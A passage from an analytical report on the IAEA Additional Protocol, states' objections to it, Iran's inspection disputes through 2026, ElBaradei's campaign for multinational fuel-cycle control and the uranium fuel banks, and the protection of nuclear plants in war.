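Each state concludes its own Protocol with the Agency. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the Protocol as a legal document that gives inspectors authority beyond what the state's safeguards agreement provides. Once in force, it binds the state like any treaty.

The state must declare much more than its nuclear material. It describes every building on each nuclear site, fuel-cycle research even if no uranium is involved, uranium mines, and workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. It also reports exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. A secret programme needs people, machines and buildings long before it has any uranium to hide, so a government hiding one would have to keep many false statements consistent. Analysts in Vienna compare the declarations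 with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images.

Inspectors also gain what the Protocol calls complementary access. They can visit any part of a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also ask to take samples at a specific location elsewhere. But the Agency may not mechanically check every declaration, and the host may cover equipment to protect commercial or military secrets. If a government cannot open a location outside its nuclear sites, it must make a reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency another way.

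An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth. Enrichment plants shed tiny uranium particles that survive cleaning, and a laboratory can often determine the enrichment level from a single particle. Sampling the air or water of a whole region would need separate approval from the Board.

### The broader conclusion

Every year the Agency states a conclusion about each country. For a state with only the ordinary agreement, it can say that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a Protocol and several years of evaluation reveal no problem, the Agency can say that *all* its nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Officials call this the broader conclusion. It is a judgement, because nobody can prove that a country as large as Kazakhstan has no hidden nuclear facility.

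According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements. A state can lose the conclusion. The Agency again did not draw it for Ukraine because, for reasons beyond the Ukrainian government's control, it could not verify some material.

The conclusion also saves money for operators and the Agency, because once the Agency is confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can inspect spent fuel there less often. Countries with very little nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, a short text that suspends most inspections. The Board tightened the standard text in 2005, and the Agency now uses its power to withhold any conclusion about states that keep the old version. By June 2025 only 13 still did, while 86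 had the new one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### How most states came to accept it

The same IAEA report counts 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025 and 47 with a safeguards agreement but no Protocol. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* calls having both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol the "gold standard". At the end of 2024, 73 per cent of states without nuclear weapons had both.

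Australia was the first state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in December 1997. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists another 27 states by the end of 2003 and 84 more in the next eight years, over ten a year. The pace then fell to between two and three a year. The list exaggerates the jump because it gives the dates of replacement agreements for Britain and 13 later members of the European Union, many of which already had Protocols. Even so, adoption clearly sped up when about one-third of all states had joined, roughly where Finnemore and Sikkink would expect it. Part of the rise came from a single decision, as 14 EU members brought their joint Protocol into force on 30 April 2004.

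EU membership has been the strongest regional pressure, since countries that joined later also took on the joint Protocol. Treaty conferences applied milder pressure. In 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty encouraged every state to conclude a Protocol, and a draft for the 2022 conference repeated the appeal. According to the website Hiroshima for Peace, the draft also said that it is "the sovereign decision of any State to conclude an additional protocol". The conference broke up over the war in Ukraine without adopting the text. The EU meanwhile describes a safeguards agreement combined with a Protocol as the "current verification standard" under the treaty, which makes a state without a Protocol look substandard even though it has broken no rule.

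Nuclear suppliers had more to offer, because they could make trade conditional on a Protocol. Australia has required one from non-nuclear buyers of its uranium since 2005. The United Arab Emirates had to bring one into force before American companies could obtain export licences under a 2009 agreement, and did so in December 2010. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promised a limited Protocol in return for a 2008 exemption from the suppliers' trade ban. The Protocol entered into force in 2014. The United States has not required a Protocol consistently; it has negotiated a cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which is not on the Agency's list of states with one.

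In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the Protocol a condition of supply for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Because the Group decides by consensus and Argentina and Brazil are members, it accepts, for the time being, a regional inspection arrangement approved by the Board instead. Argentina and Brazil have the only arrangement that qualifies. For ordinary reactors and fuel, the Group requires only the standard safeguards agreement, so a buyer can acquire a complete nuclear power programme without a Protocol unless its supplier insists on one.

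The Agency's staff promote the Protocol under a plan of action that the General Conference backed in 2000. The plan gives special attention to states with substantial nuclear activities. Yet in the year to June 2025 the staff visited Sierra Leone and joined events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. None of these five countries has a nuclear industry. Such help matters to a ministry with few lawyers, but it cannot change a policy that the president of Brazil or Egypt has already settled.

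### The case for refusing

Brazil's first argument is legal. Brazil accepts ordinary safeguards on all its nuclear material, its constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities, and it has declined a text that everyone agrees is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for the safeguards system. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, likewise insists that voluntary measures must not turn into legal obligations. The objection reflects a good understanding of norms, because if enough governments describe the Protocol as the standard, a country without one will have to explain itself even if it has no legal duty to adopt one.

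The second argument is about fairness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons permanently, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy states that it will accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until those powers have made progress towards disarmament. All five have Protocols, but each decides which measures to accept. The United States signed in 1998, brought its Protocol into force only in 2009, and can exclude anything it considers important to national security. Even Germany and Japan, which support the Protocol, insisted during the negotiations that the nuclear powers take on part of the burden.

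Brazil also has technology to protect. It enriches uranium in centrifuges that its navy developed, and it is building a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and Brazil and the inspectors took months to agree on what the inspectors could see.

Finally, Brazil and Argentina say they already have an inspection system that suits their history better. Both had secret nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to Argentina. Argentina has not signed the Protocol without Brazil, since doing so could upset the balance between them. ABACC has greatly increased trust between the two countries, but its inspectors mostly check declared material, so it does not close the gap that Iraq exploited.

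Egypt objects because Israel never joined the treaty, has a reactor outside Agency inspection, and almost certainly has nuclear weapons. Egypt refuses to take on new duties while its neighbour has none, and instead wants a zone free of nuclear weapons across the Middle East. Agency staff gave a briefing on the region's Protocols at UN talks on such a zone in September 2022, according to the United Nations (2025), but Israel stays away from the talks. Egypt's refusal has mattered more since Russia began building four large power reactors in the country.

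The complaint about fairness accurately describes who carries the burden, but it is less convincing as a reason to refuse the Protocol. A hidden weapons programme in the Middle East would threaten Egypt long before it threatened the United States, and withholding the Protocol has not induced any nuclear power to disarm. South Africa, which built and dismantled nuclear weapons before concluding a Protocol in 2002, now wants every state to have one but agrees that the choice must stay voluntary. That position seems more coherent than refusal.

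### The state-level concept

The refusers' worry that new duties might be imposed without their consent grew in 2012. Inspectors had traditionally planned their work facility by facility, according to the type and amount of material, so they spent much of their time on Canada, Germany and Japan and little on countries with small programmes. For states with the broader conclusion, the staff had begun to plan around the country as a whole and ask how it might acquire material for a bomb. They now intended to apply this "state-level concept" to all states.

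Russia led the protests, and several countries without a Protocol joined in. They objected that the Board had never approved the concept, and they feared that analysts would treat states differently for political reasons or on the word of foreign intelligence services. States without a Protocol also suspected that the Agency would subject them to something like a Protocol anyway. The staff answered that they were only using existing rights more sensibly. The General Conference asked for a report, found the 2013 version too vague, and got a much longer supplement in 2014. In the supplement, the secretariat listed the factors it would consider and promised that the concept created no new rights or obligations. The Conference then welcomed the clarifications.

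The critics had a valid objection about procedure, because the staff had been changing how the Agency worked without first asking its members. The critics did not stop the change, but they influenced its form. According to the IAEA, analysts now list the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. A route of two years or less gets more attention than one of five years or more. Analysts use standard times for a model secret plant, which leaves less room for personal judgement. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped set those times.

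By mid-2025 the Agency had applied the method to 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. But these are the least contentious cases. The Agency has not yet adapted the method for states without a Protocol, where the old dispute could easily start again.

### Iran's changes of position

Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003, after exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant, and agreed to apply it before ratification. It stopped applying the Protocol in February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. It resumed in January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six powers and stopped again in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal. Iran has never ratified the Protocol and has treated it as a concession to offer or withdraw. The Agency points out that Security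 Council resolutions still call on Iran to apply it.

During the second period, in 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access to take samples at places Iran had never declared, and found traces of uranium. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate over such undeclared material was non-compliance with its ordinary safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, and in November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Inspections stopped altogether after new attacks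 in February 2026.

A preliminary peace deal in June raised hopes, though Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) noted that Tehran and Washington gave contrasting accounts of whether inspectors would be allowed in. The fighting resumed within weeks. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto any measure.

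By late November inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. Before the attacks of 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs. Iran has not said what became of this uranium. The Agency does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting of 19 November.

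Before the September vote, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access impossible, and that the law of treaties excuses a state in such circumstances. He noted that the Agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. Yet he also said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and was simply unable to perform them. PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief wants a protocol agreed before inspectors visit the attacked sites. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry expects no improvement in cooperation while present conditions last.

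Danger may explain some of the delay at the bombed plants, although Western governments quote Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle remains. It less easily explains the delay elsewhere. The IAEA lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unharmed by the attacks of June 2025. Three are units at Bushehr, and inspectors have not recently visited the other ten. Iran has a stronger argument when it asks the Agency to keep inspection data secret, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran expects further attacks, it will also be reluctant to disclose where it keeps its uranium.

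### Who is still outside

Almost every government endorses the Protocol in some form, usually with a reminder that signing is voluntary. Formal adoption is high for a voluntary agreement, and the adopters include most of the countries that could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea.

There is also some evidence that the Protocol changes how states behave. South Korea's Protocol entered into force in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declaration, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, an experiment that ordinary safeguards had missed. The finding in Iran is stronger evidence of what inspectors can do with the extra access, because Iran's government did not want to help them. Nobody can tell how many programmes the risk of discovery has deterred, and many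 of the small states on the list had nothing to hide.

Brazil and Egypt deny that they are obliged to accept the Protocol, but they still give reasons for refusing, and Brazil offers ABACC as a substitute. Iran, by contrast, accepts the ordinary duty to admit inspectors but says it cannot carry it out. Even a country at war therefore feels obliged to invoke the norm of ordinary safeguards. The Protocol is a norm only among the states that have accepted it, while other governments are expected to accept it but can decline with modest consequences.

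That drawback matters most to countries that might want the option of building a bomb. Iran is clearly a critical state for a norm against hidden programmes, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia could become critical if regional rivalries worsen. Most states without a Protocol have no nuclear industry, and a training visit and a draft law may be enough to get them to adopt one. The others would probably respond more to a nuclear supplier's refusal to sell to them than to another appeal from the IAEA.

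## The attempt to end national fuel-making

The Additional Protocol helps inspectors find secret plants, but it cannot stop a government from building an enrichment plant openly, admitting inspectors for years and then using the plant to make material for weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who headed the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, wanted to prevent this. From 2003 he campaigned for a norm that countries should enrich uranium and separate plutonium only under multinational control. Governments never accepted the norm, though some paid for a reserve of reactor fuel.

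### Fuel and bombs from the same plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs about 4 per cent and a weapon roughly 90 per cent, according to *What Price, Peace?*, NYU Law's 2006 profile of ElBaradei. The same centrifuges can produce both, and a country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the work of making weapon material. Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, an ideal plant would remove 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 per cent, another 140 to reach 20 per cent, and only 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

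Reprocessing plants pose a similar problem. They dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb.

A government could expel the inspectors from a declared plant, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice and use the plant to make material for weapons. Specialists call this breakout. A Western diplomat quoted by NYU Law worried more that engineers would master the technique at an inspected plant and then build a secret one.

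### ElBaradei's proposal

In September 2003, a year after exiles exposed Iran's enrichment plant, ElBaradei asked members at the General Conference to consider allowing highly enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian programmes only under multilateral control, with assured fuel services in return. According to the IAEA, he suggested that the spread of the most sensitive fuel technologies could be the "Achilles' heel" of the non-proliferation system.

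In June 2004 he appointed a group of experts from 26 countries. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005), covers a range of options. The mildest would leave plants with their owners and add guarantees of supply from companies, a group of governments or the Agency. More ambitious options would turn national plants into multinational ones or build new, jointly owned ones. The experts suggested starting with long-term commercial contracts and moving gradually towards shared plants.

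The experts cited two European companies as proof that joint ownership could work. Urenco belonged to British, Dutch and German partners, while Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and supplied the countries that had helped pay for the plant. Both were less reassuring than the experts suggested. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's bomb programme, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco and later passed them to Iran and Libya, as the Washington Institute's *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* recounts. Iran bought a 10 per cent stake in Eurodif in 1974 and lent the company more than $1 billion, but never received its share of the uranium.

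The experts also declined to endorse the norm itself. They thought governments were unlikely to accept a binding rule soon and recommended voluntary arrangements instead. ElBaradei nevertheless proposed a five-year moratorium on new plants in early 2005, but the treaty conference that May ended without agreement on this or most other issues. In his Nobel Peace Prize speech in December, he again called for limits on countries' ability to produce plutonium and enriched uranium, backed by a fuel reserve under IAEA control, according to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei, IAEA Accept Nobel Peace Prize*.

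In February 2004 President George W. Bush had proposed a competing plan, under which nuclear suppliers would refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. In return, countries that gave up these technologies would have reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price. The American plan was simpler than ElBaradei's because it needed only the suppliers' agreement. But it would have let Japan, Germany and the Netherlands keep their plants while denying the technology to countries without them. ElBaradei wanted existing plants to come under multinational control too. Many governments nonetheless saw the two plans as parts of one effort to restrict them. Canada, which mines uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it, also objected to the American ban. The suppliers eventually settled for conditions on such sales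 rather than a ban.

### The right to the fuel cycle

An objection based on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defeated ElBaradei's proposal. The article provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". ElBaradei's own experts concluded from the wording and the negotiating history that a country that keeps its promise not to seek weapons may choose its own fuel cycle. They rejected the narrower reading that the article, which does not mention enrichment, protects the use of nuclear power but not every way of making the fuel. A ban on national plants would therefore change the treaty's basic bargain.

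Many countries without nuclear weapons already thought the bargain unfair, because the nuclear powers had kept their arsenals and restricted trade in nuclear technology. Now they faced a second division, between countries that could make fuel and countries that had to buy it. According to the IAEA expert report, every reprocessing plant at the time, except two in Japan, was in a country that had nuclear weapons or was outside the treaty. The experts thought countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept a binding rule only if it applied to everyone and followed further disarmament. ElBaradei largely agreed that the bargain was unfair, and compared the nuclear powers to people who "dangle a cigarette from their mouth" while telling others not to smoke.

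Most of the countries that objected had no plans to enrich uranium. But they had little to gain from giving up the right, and a concession on fuel might have encouraged demands for others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Do the Right Thing* (2009), which calls the fuel bank ElBaradei's "pet project", reported that developing countries still believed such plans infringed their sovereign rights.

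Supporters replied that a country with guaranteed fuel loses nothing of practical value. The market already served most buyers well. The experts found that in only two years, one Finnish nuclear plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. If a supplier cut off a customer for political reasons, other suppliers would step in, and the Agency could guarantee a reserve of last resort.

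A fuel guarantee was a good answer for a country that mainly wanted affordable electricity, but it was less convincing for one that feared a political embargo. The guarantors would include the governments most likely to impose an embargo, and the Agency's guarantee would need the approval of a Board made up of states. Iranian officials still say Iran lost its Eurodif uranium because the United States pressured France, and they cite this as a reason never to depend wholly on foreign suppliers. A guarantee also offers nothing to a government that wants the prestige of enrichment or the option of building a bomb.

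### Two reserves of uranium

The fuel reserves were the main part of the plan that survived. On 27 November 2009, three days before ElBaradei left office, the Board approved the Agency's role in a Russian reserve, with eight members voting against. Russia stored 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. It paid for the stock and owns it, but releases fuel at the Agency's request. The Diplomat (2019) dates the start of operations to 2010.

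In December 2010 the Board approved a second reserve, which the Agency itself would own. This time nobody voted against it, though six members abstained. The American investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million, the largest donation, according to Proto Thema's *EU hails inauguration of international uranium bank in Kazakhstan* (2017). The other donors included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The $150 million total was meant to last at least 20 years.

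The reserve still took almost nine years to open. The Board approved an agreement with Kazakhstan in June 2015 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *IAEA approves the LEU bank in Kazakhstan*, 2015), and the storage building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant opened in August 2017. The first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019, and a second delivery that December completed the stock of 90 tonnes. According to the IAEA, this is enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times. The host plant said that no country had asked for any of it (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*).

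The bank may still be useful despite its lack of customers, since it exists for emergencies and the commercial market has kept working. But it was also supposed to persuade countries not to build their own plants, and there is little sign that it has. To get the bank approved, its supporters had to drop the condition that made it part of ElBaradei's norm. The experts of 2005 had expected buyers to renounce enrichment, at least for the length of the supply contract, and to accept the Additional Protocol. The bank requires neither, and the Board's decision expressly preserves every member's right to make its own fuel.

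### Should a Director General campaign?

Some critics thought ElBaradei should not have been campaigning at all. A senior American official told NYU Law that ElBaradei "went well beyond his mandate" in his Nobel speech. On this view, a Director General should report facts about nuclear facilities and leave world politics to governments. *A Change in Leadership at the IAEA* (Acton 2009) criticised ElBaradei for speaking out on disarmament, sanctions against Iran and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict while hesitating to use the Agency's full powers against countries that obstructed inspectors. Acton believed that this had lost the Agency the trust of many governments, some of them outside the West.

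ElBaradei's defenders valued his independence. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that inspections at 141 sites had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, and later investigations proved him right. American officials then tried to deny him a third term, but no other government publicly joined them and he was re-elected in June 2005. Four months later he and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize. New norms need someone to promote them, and a Director General who waits for all the major powers to agree will seldom propose anything they dislike.

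The fuel campaign gives little support to the charge that ElBaradei exceeded his mandate. The Statute allows the Agency to store and supply nuclear material, and he put his idea to the members, commissioned a study and left the decision to the Board. A better criticism is that his other disputes made him a poor advocate for this norm. He needed American support while the American government was trying to remove him. Western diplomats also complained that he had little sympathy for halting enrichment in Iran, the country that had done most to prompt the proposal.

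ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, promised a quieter style, and the Board approved the Agency's own fuel bank a year after he took over. His less divisive manner may have helped, but ElBaradei had already spent years making the idea familiar, and most of the money was in place when Amano took office.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

In 2009 the UAE promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. American officials called this the "gold standard" for nuclear cooperation and for years sought the same promise from Saudi Arabia, which refused. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that could lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

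The agreement provides for a two-year joint study, after which the two governments may allow enrichment to 5 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). A further study could lead to enrichment of up to 20 per cent. One reported option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

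Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement gives inspectors short-notice access to sites involved in the cooperation, but apparently not to suspected secret sites elsewhere. This matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built a bomb.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement upholds "the highest standards" of non-proliferation (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Other supporters argue that if the United States refuses to help Saudi Arabia, Russia or China will help instead, with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far, and that Russia prefers to sell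 reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel.

A plant run by Americans would probably be safer than one run by Saudi Arabia alone, and in that respect it resembles the multinational plants ElBaradei wanted. But the host could seize it in a crisis. Even if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may still be able to enrich alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). The UAE can ask to reopen its own agreement if a neighbour gets better terms.

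President Trump announced in July that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but its text does not include this condition. The administration sent the deal to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that it should enter into force later that month, although the newly elected Democratic majorities could make it hard to carry out.

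### A shared plant for Iran

Multinational enrichment returned to diplomacy in 2025 as a possible compromise with Iran. In May, Iranian media reported a plan for a joint enrichment venture with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. On 31 May the United States made its own offer, which included a regional consortium, an idea Oman had first raised. The IAEA and the United States would monitor the plants, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) reported in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* that Iran could continue low-level enrichment while the countries worked out the details.

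The United States wanted the plant outside Iran, but a senior Iranian official told Axios that Iran would accept a consortium only on its own territory. Location mattered more than ownership, because a government can seize a plant on its own soil whoever owns it. The Washington Institute called such consortia "face-saving steps" and doubted that the region needed more fuel. Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks after the American offer.

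The two governments tried again in Geneva in February 2026. Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to supply research reactors. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered free fuel for those reactors if Iran gave up enrichment. Witkoff said the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, finds the refusal unsurprising, since Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal and joined in bombing Iran during earlier talks. Two days after the Geneva meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

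The preliminary deal of June 2026 called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium at a minimum, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran has since repeated that it will not send the material abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

### A right that governments still claim

Governments endorsed the fuel bank much more readily than the norm against national fuel-making. No country with a large enrichment industry offered to give up national control for good, so ElBaradei did not have the support of any critical state. The American government wanted newcomers to show restraint, but most of them wanted equal treatment.

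No treaty contains the norm either. The nearest thing to formal adoption was the UAE's promise, which the United States obtained as a condition of trade. Russia invited other countries to buy shares in an enrichment centre at Angarsk. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia bought shares, but Russia kept control and gave them no access to the technology.

The countries that most wanted their own enrichment plants went ahead with them. Brazil opened one in 2006, North Korea showed one to American visitors in 2010, and Iran expanded its programme until the attacks of 2025. Most countries with reactors still buy enriched uranium abroad, but they also did so before 2003, because it is cheaper than building a plant.

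Iran and Saudi Arabia claim a right to enrich uranium rather than pleading special circumstances. ElBaradei's own experts read the law as supporting that claim, as long as the two countries keep their other promises under the treaty. The American government, by contrast, sounds defensive. It had to send Congress a report explaining why it would not require the Additional Protocol from Saudi Arabia, and it presents the safeguards agreement as an adequate substitute.

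## The protection of nuclear plants in war

ElBaradei asked governments to give up plants they owned or wanted, and they refused. Rafael Grossi, who became Director General in December 2019, was more cautious when war reached Ukraine's nuclear plants in 2022, restating safety principles that governments had already accepted. Hardly any government has spoken against these principles, but armies have broken them many times.

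### The law before 2022

The strictest rule is Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on wars between states that is unrelated to the IAEA's own Additional Protocol. It forbids attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The article gives similar protection to military targets at or near a plant, and it requires governments to try not to put any there.

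A plant loses its protection if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, contains the ban without this exception. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, pointed out the difference at a panel described in VCDNP's *Nuclear Sites at Risk and the IAEA’s Seven Pillars* (2023). It is unclear how the two texts would work together in practice.

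Article 56 covers nuclear power stations but not enrichment plants or research reactors, and it binds only the parties to the protocol. Russia and Ukraine are parties, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Countries outside the protocol must still follow the general laws of war, which forbid targeting civilians or causing them harm that is excessive for the military gain.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was subject to IAEA inspection. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the entire safeguards system and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Agency's Board and General Conference also condemned Israel, and Israel lost the Agency's technical assistance, as Naharnet's *Iran withdraws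 resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* recalls.

The General Conference then adopted several more general texts. In 1985 it warned that an attack could spread radioactivity well beyond the country attacked, and in 1987 it pressed for an international agreement on the subject. In 1990 it declared that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. A 2009 decision, initiated by Iran, repeated that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute. But the Conference can only make recommendations, and states have not concluded the agreement it wanted. The nearest equivalents are regional. An African treaty bans such attacks on that continent, and India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two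 countries have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992.

An attacker can get around these texts in two ways. It can dispute that the target was peaceful, and if it is a permanent member of the Security Council or has one as an ally, a veto will stop the Council from acting.

### Seven pillars made from existing rules

Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on the first day of the invasion, 24 February 2022. On 2 March Grossi presented the Board of Governors with seven "indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety and security in war. Two days later Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in a battle that set fire to a training building.

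| Pillar | What went wrong at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact | Shells damaged buildings in 2022; drones struck the plant in April 2024, one of them hitting a reactor dome |
| Safety and security systems work at all times | The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 removed the main source of cooling water |
| Staff can do their jobs and decide free of undue pressure | Ukrainian operators worked under armed occupation, and many left |
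| The site has secure power from the grid | The plant lost all outside power at least ten times |
| Supplies and transport continue without interruption | The front line cut the normal routes for spare parts and staff |
| Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work | Monitoring stations around the plant went offline |
| The plant can communicate reliably with its regulator | Telephone and internet links failed within days of the capture |

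Anna Hajduk Bradford, then head of the Agency's division for the safety of nuclear installations, told the VCDNP panel in August 2023 that the war had breached every pillar but had not caused an accident.

According to VCDNP, Grossi drew the pillars from existing IAEA safety standards and security guidance. For example, a plant should have reliable outside power in peacetime too. He therefore needed no treaty or vote and could present the pillars within a week of the invasion, whereas the Amendment on physical protection took eleven years to enter into force. A government that objected would have been objecting to rules its own experts had helped to write. Finnemore and Sikkink advise norm entrepreneurs to tie a new norm to an accepted one, and the pillars are an unusually clear example of this approach.

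The pillars also cover some dangers that Article 56 omits. The treaty forbids attacks, but it does not mention an occupying army that pressures reactor operators, or power lines. An army can cut off the electricity for a plant's cooling pumps by hitting a substation many kilometres away.

Basing the pillars on safety standards also has a drawback. Those standards are written for operators and regulators, who cannot stop an attack. The pillars describe the condition a plant must be in but not how either army must behave, so each army can endorse them and blame the other for every breach.

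### Five principles for one plant

In September 2022, after his first visit to Zaporizhzhia, Grossi proposed a protection zone around the plant. He negotiated with Russia and Ukraine for months without success, because Ukraine wanted the Russian troops out and Russia would not withdraw them. He then narrowed his request to five principles, which he presented to the Security Council on 30 May 2023.

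Unlike the pillars, the principles were instructions to soldiers. Under them, nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it, use it as a base for heavy weapons or for troops who could attack from there, or endanger its outside power supply. Both sides should protect its essential equipment from attack and sabotage, and neither should undermine the other four commitments.

Grossi left out the question of who should control the plant. The second principle restricts the weapons that Russia may keep there but does not require its troops to leave. For Ukraine this was a serious omission, because it saw the occupation as the main danger. Russia, however, would probably not have tolerated any other version. Members of the Council spoke in favour of the principles a week before the Kakhovka dam collapsed, but they did not vote on them, and neither Russia nor Ukraine signed anything.

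### Resident staff, public reports and truces

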